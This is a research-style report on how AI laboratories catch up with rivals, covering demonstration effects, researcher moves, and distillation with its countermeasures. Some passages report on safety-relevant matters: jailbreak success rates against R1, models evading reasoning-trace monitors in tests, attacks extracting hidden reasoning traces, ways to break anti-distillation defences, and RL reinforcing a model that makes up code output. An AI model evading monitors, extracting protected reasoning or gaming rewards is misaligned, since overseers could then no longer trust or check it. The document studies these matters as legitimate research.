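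Now a rival announces that the method works but does not explain how. The laboratory's chance of success rises to 30%, which gives the attempt an expected value of $150 million. The laboratory should now try the method, even though it is no better at carrying it out than before. But coming second may reduce the prize, and if success is now worth less than about $333 million, the attempt still isn't worth making.

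The announcement also affects how the laboratory should react to failure. Without it, three failed attempts should reduce the laboratory's confidence that the method can work from 50% to 26%:

0.5 × 0.7³ / (0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5) = 0.26

After repeated failures, giving up would be sensible, but a laboratory that knows a rival has succeeded can blame its own execution and keep trying. MacKenzie compares this to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who is less likely to be put off by early falls if an older sibling can already ride.

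A demonstration saves even more time if it rules out dead ends. If only one of four equally promising designs works, a laboratory that tries them one at a time will need an average of 2.5 attempts. A hint that eliminates two of the wrong designs cuts the average to 1.5. If each attempt takes three months, the hint saves three months on average.

In this example, the demonstration removes doubt that the method can work, while know-how would raise the follower's 30% chance of getting it to work. That chance also depends on the follower's absorptive capacity, and therefore on its own research.

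Governments responded in roughly this way to the first atomic bombs. After the Americans used them in 1945, the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into an all-out programme. Fear of the West was another reason for the expansion, so the demonstration doesn't fully explain it. But Soviet scientists knew that the Americans had succeeded with both uranium and plutonium, which gave them the confidence to concentrate on plutonium first. Britain's test in 1952 weakened a widespread belief in France that only a superpower could build a bomb, and the French government committed to a weapons programme two years later.

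The TEA laser was also a surprise. Its Canadian inventors had gone ahead despite assurances that the principle could not possibly work. Most British scientists learned that it did work from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, about five months before the first journal article. Even before the demonstration, one British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians on a more advanced version, though they had apparently not thought of the simpler one.

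### o1 and AlphaFold 2

OpenAI's announcement of o1 fits the model well. Its charts of accuracy against thinking time showed rivals that the approach was worth pursuing, but OpenAI withheld the training method. The announcement also didn't rule out every dead end, such as the tree search that failed for DeepSeek.

Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1-preview, but the demonstration effect is only one possible reason, because much of the groundwork was already public. Cloutier and colleagues suggest that rivals could also have guessed OpenAI's direction from its hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for his work on poker-playing programs. DeepSeek released its first preview only ten weeks after o1-preview, which would be very fast if the project had begun on the day o1-preview launched.

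DeepSeek and Moonshot announced R1 and Kimi k1.5 on the same day. Both may have been reacting to o1, or both may have been working from the same published ideas. Internal records of when each company moved people and chips to the project would help settle the question, but neither has published them.

Epoch AI's other example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics with far less money than Google came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. But academics had studied protein structure for decades, so this team may already have had most of the necessary skills. Coming close is also easier than matching the original, and the seven months include the time needed to work out the missing parts of the method.

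Neither case shows how long the followers would have taken if the leader had kept quiet. The demonstration probably brought their work forward, since it gave them a good reason to spend more on it, but nobody has measured by how much.

### How Chinese laboratories describe keeping up

Lambert says the Chinese laboratories he visited have a proof of concept and know what the result should look like. Because they don't need to invent the next o1, their researchers can concentrate on making a known kind of model as good and as cheap as possible. He thinks their practical training suits this work, but he is less sure that it suits inventing something new. Some Chinese academics told his group that they want researchers to take more risks.

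Other insiders describe a more mechanical process. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* collects claims they made in Beijing in early 2026. Some said that DeepSeek supplies the rest of the industry with a strong base model, and one said that months of experiments could produce a worse result than waiting for its next release.

They also described a trade in expert-labelled training data. In their example, a leading laboratory pays a supplier about $10 million for a data set and gets exclusive use of it for a month or two. Chinese firms then buy part of it for $1 million to $2 million. If this is common, a lag of a few months may mostly be the time it takes for the exclusive period to end and a training run to finish, and have little to do with tacit knowledge.

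AI Proem did not verify these claims, though the account of the data trade resembles Lambert's description of followers buying RL environments at a discount. The claim about DeepSeek looks much weaker, since Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training its own K2 model on about 15 trillion further tokens. Lambert points out that laboratories would not spend so much on base models if DeepSeek's were good enough. One Chinese laboratory told him how long its pre-training run had lasted, and he thought the length alone was a serious risk to the company.

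### Researchers who change employer

Cloutier and colleagues describe an exodus of Meta's researchers to the French startup Mistral by June 2023. They credit Mixtral-8x7B, which Mistral released that December, with moving open-weight models towards GPT-4's level. Meta kept some of what the departing researchers knew, and it still released Llama 2 in July 2023.

This is consistent with the idea that experienced people can give a new company a quick start, but the founders' reputation may also have helped Mistral raise money and hire others. The founders' experience also did not keep the company near the frontier. By late 2026, its best model trailed open models from four Chinese laboratories.

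A laboratory can still release new models after losing an important researcher. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November 2026, after Lin Junyang, a leading figure behind its Qwen models, had left. Some of AI Proem's contacts blamed a delay at DeepSeek on rivals poaching important staff, while others thought the company was still working on an efficiency breakthrough.

Epoch AI doubts that the movement of researchers favours followers overall. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, but many others leave universities for companies with more computing power. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there, which limits how much experience returns to China.

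Collins found that visits could transfer some of the same know-how as hiring, but visits between American and Chinese laboratories are now difficult. Lambert says that visa problems keep most Chinese researchers out of the United States. Americans can visit China more easily, but on Lambert's trip two to four communications or operations staff usually sat in on the meetings, and DeepSeek did not receive his group.

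## Experiments on distillation

A follower can train its model on what a rival's model writes, a method called distillation. The model being trained is called the student, and the model it learns from is called the teacher. In experiments, students often pick up a teacher's way of solving problems quickly and cheaply, but gain much less of its knowledge.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

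Distillation began as a way to shrink models, not to copy rivals. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted small networks that behaved like large ones but needed less computing power to run. Ordinary training gives a network only the correct answer for each example. In distillation, the small network also learns from the probabilities that a trained network, the teacher, assigns to every possible answer. Even the probabilities for wrong answers are informative. For example, a good image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot.

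The student learns to match all of these probabilities. For each example, the training program calculates a loss:

*L* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log *q*(*a*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability the teacher gives to answer *a*, *q*(*a*) is the student's probability, and the sum runs over all possible answers. For a language model, the answers are the tokens that could come next. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A student that gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.89. The lowest possible loss is 0.80, which the student reaches when its probabilities equal the teacher's.

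A confident teacher's smallest probabilities hardly affect this loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften both models' probabilities with a setting called the temperature, *T*. They raise each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescale the results to sum to 1. If a teacher gives 99% to the BMW, 0.99% to the garbage truck and 0.01% to the carrot, a temperature of 2 changes these to about 90%, 9% and 1%.

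On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. When the small network (the student) was also trained to match the outputs of the large one (the teacher), it made only 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected one setting, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for pictures of other digits.

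### Learning from text alone

A closed rival usually sends back text without the probabilities. The follower collects questions, records the rival's answers and fine-tunes its student to predict each answer one token at a time. The loss is now

*L* = −Σ log *q*(*x*ₜ | question, *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *x*ₜ is token number *t* of the teacher's answer. If the answer has three tokens, to which the student gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22 = 1.02. The second token contributes the most because the student found it hardest to predict.

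One answer reveals less than a full set of probabilities, but the difference averages out over many answers. In the earlier example, the teacher would write the first token about seven times in ten, the second twice and the third once, and the student's average loss over those ten answers would again be 0.89. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, prove that training on text pushes a student in the same direction, on average, as matching the probabilities, but with more noise. The proof assumes that the follower samples the teacher's answers at a temperature of 1.

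A follower can also use a rival's model to score the student's answers during reinforcement learning. This isn't distillation in the sense used here, because the student never trains on the rival model's solutions, although the rival model's scores still affect what it learns.

### Alpaca, Vicuna and the imitation of style

In early 2023, academics built cheap chatbots, the best known being Alpaca and Vicuna, by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA models on text from OpenAI's models. Vicuna's developers used GPT-4 as the judge and claimed that their model reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Many people in the industry concluded that companies with closed models would soon have no advantage.

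In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the fine-tuned models did no better than the original models, and sometimes did worse.

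These are the percentages of factual questions that the LLaMA models answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Narrow imitation closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger LLaMA model and ChatGPT, while broad imitation widened the gap.

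The crowd workers had been responding largely to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model did so 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. In one example, the imitator explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had. The explanation was completely wrong, but a reader who didn't know the subject could easily have missed that.

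Gudibande and colleagues think a model learns most of what it knows in pre-training, which uses perhaps a thousand times as much text as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to draw on that knowledge. If the teacher's answers contain facts the student doesn't know, the student may learn to guess. Larger base models improved the results much more than more imitation data did. However, ChatGPT may have trained on some of the test questions, which would exaggerate its lead in the study.

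### What reasoning traces changed

An ordinary chatbot answer mostly gives a result. A reasoning trace also shows how the teacher model divided up the problem, checked its work and abandoned a bad approach. A student model can apply those methods to new problems, whereas a copied fact helps with only a few questions. But base models had also improved a great deal by 2025, so the traces explain only part of the gains that followed.

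In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that 1,000 examples could be enough for distillation. They started with about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and collected a Google Gemini model's reasoning traces and answers. After discarding failed requests and badly formatted questions, they removed every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the Qwen models' attempts, but none of its own solutions went into the training data. From the remaining questions, the researchers picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces.

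Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $14, not counting the base model or the Gemini answers. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers made the model think for longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. Gemini scored 60.0%, which is one more correct answer on the 30-question exam.

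The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on a thousand examples picked at random produced a score of 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 took 56 times as much computing as training on the selected thousand and gave no clear improvement over it. Only 53.6% of the selected traces ended in a correct answer, according to the grader, so the student must have benefited from the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the student could already reason after pre-training and that the examples only activated the ability.

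s1 did less well outside mathematics. With the extra thinking time, it beat o1-preview by 12 points on the AIME but trailed it 59.6% to 73.3% on GPQA Diamond, where scientific knowledge matters more.

DeepSeek ran a much larger experiment when it released R1. It fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 examples and used no reinforcement learning on them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in percent, for R1, the four students based on Qwen, and GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model:

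| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32-billion student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 14-billion student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 7-billion student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5-billion student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o comfortably in mathematics, but it scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test where guessing gets 25%. Size seems to matter more for knowledge than for mathematics. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student, based on Meta's Llama, beat the 32-billion Qwen student by three points on GPQA Diamond but did slightly worse on the AIME.

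Epoch AI worries that developers are more likely to tune distilled models to particular benchmarks. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on Ai2's fully open model, provides some evidence of this. It reports that the 32-billion-parameter R1 student scored 70.3% on the 2024 AIME but 56.3% on the 2025 AIME. R1 itself scored 75% on one of the two 2025 exams, about five points below its 2024 result. Different testers produced these figures, and the exams are short, but the student appears to have lost more than its teacher on new questions.

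### How much computing a teacher saves

The amount of computing that distillation appears to save depends heavily on the test. When Epoch AI compared models distilled from R1 with ordinary models, distillation seemed to reduce the pre-training computing needed by a factor of several on GPQA Diamond, but by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. A developer interested in a single skill could therefore save far more than one that wanted to match a frontier model on all skills.

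Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen 3 32B and came close to Qwen's results. The later Olmo 3.1 scored higher than Qwen on the 2025 AIME (78.1% to 70.9%) but lower on GPQA (57.5% to 67.3%). Because Ai2 combined distillation with many other improvements, Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. Ai2 also had to build its own base model, which took about 47 of the 56 days needed to train the original Olmo 3 Think.

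Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, looked for general rules. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and measured how well each predicted new text. With ordinary training, the error follows a formula:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + (*A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*)^*γ*

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data were. The researchers estimate the other constants from their training runs. Each further increase in size or data reduces the error by less. A distilled student's error also depends on its teacher's error. The teacher's size and training data matter only because they affect the teacher's error.

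Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only up to a certain amount of computing, which was higher for larger students. With enough data and computing, ordinary training did at least as well. A firm that would have to train a teacher for only one student should train the student directly.

A follower that distills a rival's model avoids this problem because the rival has already paid to train the teacher. But during pre-training these students learned from the teacher's full output probabilities, which a closed rival doesn't normally provide. The saving may be quite different for a follower that fine-tunes on text.

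Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher beyond some point made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well. They call this the capacity gap. Javaheri and colleagues saw a hint of it in a 7-billion-parameter student, which did slightly better with a teacher of its own size than with one twice as large. Two teachers designed for long reasoning gave even worse results, but the tests capped answers at 2,048 tokens, which may have penalised students that had learned to reason at length.

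Small distilled models can still be good enough for many users. Epoch AI reports that voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

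DeepSeek found that distillation worked much better than RL for a model of moderate size. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47% on the AIME after RL, and 72.6% when it was trained on R1's answers instead. DeepSeek's early RL experiments on smaller models failed to raise AIME scores at all, as the models tended to repeat themselves.

Javaheri and colleagues reached the opposite result on easier mathematics. They used the same questions for both methods, and a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained with RL served as the teacher for all but the smallest student. These are average scores, in percent, on three sets of problems:

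| Student | Untrained base | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |

RL beat distillation in seven of the eight models tested, including two larger ones not shown here. Distillation followed by RL did best in all five models that received both. Adding distillation before RL gained 0.5 to 1.3 points for the Qwen models and more than six points for Gemma and Llama. Some of this gain may come from the extra training.

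Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the exception. It often wrote Python code and then made up the output. RL reinforced this behavior because the made-up output was often correct. Distillation removed it because the teacher's solutions contained no such code.

Differences in teachers and tests may help explain why the two studies disagree. R1 was far stronger than its 32-billion-parameter student, whereas the 14-billion-parameter teacher was only modestly better than some of its students. Javaheri and colleagues found that, at 32 billion parameters, ByteDance's RL-trained DAPO model averaged 93.6% on their three tests, against 91.4% for DeepSeek's distilled model. On the harder AIME, however, the ByteDance model scored 50%, well below the distilled model's 72.6%. RL's advantage may therefore disappear when the problems are hard and a much stronger teacher is available.

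A measure called pass@*k* helps to explain why the two methods work well together. It is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a question is correct. If a tester samples *n* answers and *c* of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. With three correct answers out of ten, pass@1 is 30%, but pass@5 is already 92%.

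RL raised pass@1 more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@*k* more at high values of *k*. In other words, RL made models more reliable on problems they could already solve, while distillation gave them at least a small chance of solving more of the others.

Suppose that after RL, one model always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest, so its score is 60% however many attempts it gets. A distilled model always solves 50% and has a 5% chance on each attempt at another 40%. Its pass@1 is 52%, but its pass@64 is 88%. If the developer trains the distilled model with RL and draws 16 attempts per question, each question in that 40% has a 56% chance of producing at least one correct attempt to reinforce. The first model would never produce a correct attempt at the questions it fails, so further RL would have nothing to reinforce on them.

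The difference comes from what each method penalises. In distillation, the loss is large whenever the student gives a low probability to something the teacher wrote, so the student spreads its probability widely to cover everything the teacher might write. Some of that probability goes to wrong answers. RL rewards any correct answer, so a model can do well by concentrating on one approach that works and neglecting the others. Javaheri and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument but call its application to pass@*k* speculative.

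Some evidence suggests the same pattern outside mathematics. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) reports that a distilled model for planning robots' tasks succeeded 85.4% of the time on one benchmark with a single attempt and 97.0% with ten. Developers can use RL to try to close that gap.

Developers can also combine distillation and reinforcement learning (RL) in one step. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), the teacher's preferences adjust how strongly RL reinforces the student's own attempts. The combined method beat both RL and conventional distillation in mathematics for all three students tested. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter open model, so the result doesn't show that a follower could do the same with a rival's closed model.

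All this evidence comes from models far smaller than those at the frontier. Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to test distillation followed by RL only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and only in mathematics. Distilling before RL is probably still the right order for larger models, since DeepSeek also fine-tuned R1 on examples before giving it more RL. It is unknown how many points training on a closed rival's answers would add at that scale.

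### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Busbridge and colleagues trained some students that predicted text better than their teachers. This is possible because a student can be larger than its teacher or train on more data. But the result came from small models, and a lower prediction error doesn't necessarily mean better performance on useful tasks. Gudibande and colleagues regard the teacher's ability as a rough ceiling for a student that only imitates.

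A follower can try to raise this ceiling by keeping only the teacher's best answers. If the teacher solves a problem 20% of the time, a follower that asks eight times and can check the answers has an 83% chance of getting at least one correct solution to train on. A student trained on such solutions might become more reliable than its teacher. But when Javaheri and colleagues tried this with eight attempts per question, scores rose by only about one point, and 32 or 64 attempts did slightly worse than eight.

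RL is a more promising way past the teacher because the reward comes from a checker and doesn't depend on what the teacher can do. DeepScaleR used RL to improve on the smallest R1 student, though it remained far below R1. DeepSeek concludes in *DeepSeek-R1* that distillation is economical and effective, but that going further may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL. Both are expenses that a follower hopes to avoid.

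### Whether safety training carries over

A model that copies a teacher model's style can also pick up some of its caution. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid toxic language and refuse questionable requests, and Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models became much less toxic than the original LLaMA models as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers.

But a student can learn to refuse only if its training data contain refusals. The 1,000 examples used to train s1 came from exams, competitions and puzzles, which give a model little practice in refusing dangerous requests. RL that rewards only correct answers doesn't provide that practice either.

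The teacher's own safety training may also be weak. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of risky questions, and to 85.9% when testers added jailbreaks, instructions designed to get around a model's safety training. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model, gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the questions with jailbreaks. DeepSeek's risk-control system cut R1's rate on those questions to 4.3%, but that system is separate from the model's weights, and a student trained on R1's answers would not acquire it.

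## Tests of defences against distillation

When a company sells access to a model, rivals can train their own models on the text it produces. To make this harder, the company can hide or summarise the model's reasoning, alter the text to make it less useful for training, look for suspicious accounts, restrict who may use the model, or make the model refuse requests in certain fields. Most published experiments cover hidden reasoning and altered text, which outside researchers can try on open models. The evidence on account detection comes almost entirely from the providers, because only they have the logs.

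### Hidden and summarised reasoning

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces in 2024 partly to protect its competitive advantage. It also hoped to monitor the traces for signs of trouble, such as a model manipulating a user. Traces are useful for this only if training hasn't pushed the model to make them look acceptable, so OpenAI decided against such training. Because it didn't want customers to see the unfiltered text that might result, it gave them a summary written by a model and trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

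OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages. Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that developers had to pay for reasoning tokens they could not read. Monitoring the traces has also been less reliable than OpenAI hoped. In September 2026 the company reported that its Astra-class models could evade its trace monitors, though mostly in tests that instructed them to.

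To find out how much protection hiding gives, OpenAI trained copies of one student model on either summaries or full traces from an Astra-class model doing programming and defensive security work. It then gave both copies a little RL and tested their cyber skills. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) gives these scores, in percent, for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens:

| Test | Summaries, before RL | Full traces, before RL | Summaries, after RL | Full traces, after RL |
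|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 13.9 | 20.3 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | 1.5 | 13.3 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Students learned more from full traces, but after RL those trained on summaries still reached 73% to 80% of the full-trace scores. Summaries could produce the better student when the token budget for reasoning was small. At about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after RL, compared with 13.6% for the one trained on full traces.

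Javaheri and colleagues found that hiding reasoning traces gave almost no protection against distillation in mathematics. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. One student learned only from answers and summaries, which described each step and its main result but left out the full derivations. Immediately after distillation, it did worse than a student trained on full traces. After reinforcement learning, the gap on the harder problems had essentially disappeared. The same happened when the teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

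The two studies tested different skills, and OpenAI used only light RL. Javaheri and colleagues also assumed a more resourceful follower, one that would do more than use the summaries as given. Their students were tiny compared with commercial models, so OpenAI's experiment is probably the better guide to long security tasks. But OpenAI has an interest in showing that its protection works, and judging by its own figures, summaries seem to slow a follower down rather than stop it.

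Hiding reasoning traces also gives no protection if the traces leak. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that researchers recovered hidden traces from major providers that year, and that the same attacks stopped working after they reported the problem. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported a real attempt, begun in July, to extract protected reasoning.

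OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes a layered defence. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and separate classifiers check the requests and the output. In OpenAI's tests, six attacking models tried to extract reasoning from earlier questions, adapting to the replies. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and the safeguards had changed, so the tests don't show how much each contributed.

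Even if only 0.2% of attacks succeed, a follower can still collect enough traces by trying often enough. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to train s1. If each successful attack yields one trace, collecting 1,000 would have taken about 1,900 attacks at the old rate and would take 500,000 at the new one, which a provider is much more likely to notice.

Anthropic announced similar classifiers in October and said they had cut the reasoning people could extract through its own platform to between a tenth and a hundredth of its former level, or less. It said that under 0.1% of requests were wrongly blocked, and admitted that it charges for blocked requests and that some developers had to redesign their software. OpenAI has published no comparable error rate. Its new models also discard earlier reasoning if a developer's software edits the conversation that came before it, for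 example to shorten it. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse.

### Antidistillation sampling

A provider can try to make a reasoning trace bad training material instead of hiding it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this during generation, by steering the teacher model towards tokens that would make a student model trained on them perform worse.

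The provider doesn't know which student a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It first works out which change to the stand-in's parameters would most increase its error on a chosen task, such as mathematics. Then it saves a second copy with a small change in that direction. If the worsened copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, learning to write that token should push a student in the same harmful direction. The harm score for a token *x* is

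Δ(*x*) = [log *s*′(*x*) − log *s*(*x*)] / *ε*

where *s* is the probability from the stand-in, *s*′ is the probability from the worsened copy, and *ε* sets the size of the change. The teacher then picks its next token with a probability proportional to

exp[log *p*(*x*) / *T* + *λ*Δ(*x*)]

Here *p* is the teacher's normal probability, *T* is the temperature and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher would normally choose one token 60% of the time and another 40%, with harm scores of −1 and 1. At a temperature of 1 and a strength of 0.5, the probabilities become 36% and 64%, so the teacher now usually writes the token that was normally its second choice. At high strengths it may write tokens it would normally almost never use.

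Savani and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student from a different model family than the stand-in. When the teacher still answered 70% of questions correctly, training on its traces left the student worse than before distillation. Making the teacher's writing more random also left the student worse, but only once the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%.

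The defence still makes the provider's own output much worse. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss of accuracy at roughly 40% for the student and 20% for the teacher. Accuracy doesn't capture all the damage, because a trace can descend into repetition, nonsense or another language and still end in the right answer. The provider also has to run both copies of the stand-in for every token.

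### Variants from 2026

Newer methods try to harm the student without making the text obviously worse. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) instructed a second language model to rewrite each finished trace so that it was less useful for training but kept its meaning and answer. This cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more accuracy, perhaps because they learned the flawed reasoning more thoroughly.

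Ma and colleagues also used rewriting to plant a watermark, an unusual association between a trigger and a response that a student model picks up in training. The provider can later test a suspected copy for this association. Ma and colleagues report almost no false alarms. A watermark doesn't stop anyone from training on the text, but it could give the provider evidence afterwards.

Customers dislike obviously damaged text, and rivals can see that it is unreliable. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) therefore make fewer changes. They delete some of the sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning without adding facts or calculations, such as a plan or a decision to check an earlier step. The method consistently hindered distillation across two teachers and four students, and it left the teachers' answers unchanged.

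Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train a small add-on that adjusts the teacher's logits, the scores it uses to calculate next-token probabilities, in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*. The provider needs a stand-in student only while training the add-on, so this defence slows the model down much less than antidistillation sampling does. The add-on substantially reduced imitation, and the teacher performed nearly as well as before.

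### The same defences against a stronger follower

Libon and colleagues criticise most studies of altered text for assuming an unusually passive opponent that asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Whether a defence works depends on how many requests the follower can make, how many good questions it has, and what the provider's API lets it do. Small changes to these assumptions reversed the verdict on antidistillation sampling. The researchers worry that lawyers and regulators will rely on protection that a more determined follower could overcome. In other fields of machine-learning security, defences have passed their first tests and then failed once attackers adapted.

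Javaheri and colleagues gave the student RL before measuring how well a defence had worked. They know of no earlier study that did this, although a serious follower would almost certainly use RL. They tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. For a teacher that normally scores 80%, those cuts would mean scores of 72%, 56% and 11%.

Before RL, students trained on the altered text did worse than one trained on normal text. After RL, the students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up. They also did better than a model that had received RL without any distillation, so a follower would still have gained from using the altered text. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the students, and at that setting the teacher was nearly useless to everyone. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be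 too much for a commercial provider to accept.

The experiment used a student model with only half a billion parameters and tested it only on mathematics. It also doesn't show that trace rewriting or logit adapters would fail in the same way. But a provider shouldn't count on the 61.3% reduction that Ma and colleagues report until someone has measured it after RL.

### Why honest users pay for these defences

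A provider sees the same request whether a mathematician asks its model for a proof to understand it or a rival asks for the proof to train on it. Leaving out steps would make the proof less useful to both, and a customer who finds the answers unhelpful can switch to a competitor that includes the steps.

Javaheri and colleagues argue that this problem affects any defence applied to individual answers. If a rewritten trace keeps the information a reader needs, it also keeps much of the information needed to train a student model. Later reinforcement learning can make up for a lot of rough or missing detail.

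People and models don't learn in exactly the same way, though, and *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) tries to exploit the difference. Its method removes the teacher model's self-talk, which gives human readers little information but is hard for a student model to predict. The method preserves meaning well, but Ma and colleagues think it has a limited effect on students.

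Hartman and colleagues point out that summaries can introduce errors or leave out the step a reader most wanted to check. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that the trace often contains the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong, so a company that can't read it may notice too late to prevent damage. But summaries also help prevent leaks of the passwords and other private data that traces sometimes contain.

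### Detection across many accounts

Thousands of similar requests may reveal much more about the sender's purpose than a single request for a proof. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. It looks innocent on its own, but becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Shared payment methods, matching internet addresses and synchronised timing can connect the accounts. Unlike altering the text of answers, this detection doesn't make them worse for other customers.

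Distillation campaigns are hard to detect in time. They spread their requests over many accounts and cloud services, and Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the suspicious requests with ordinary ones. Javaheri and colleagues think providers have mostly detected campaigns only after the rival had the data. Anthropic did catch one campaign before the rival had released the model it was training. OpenAI says it now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, but that figure doesn't show how many distilling accounts it misses or how many of the accounts it acts against belong to honest customers.

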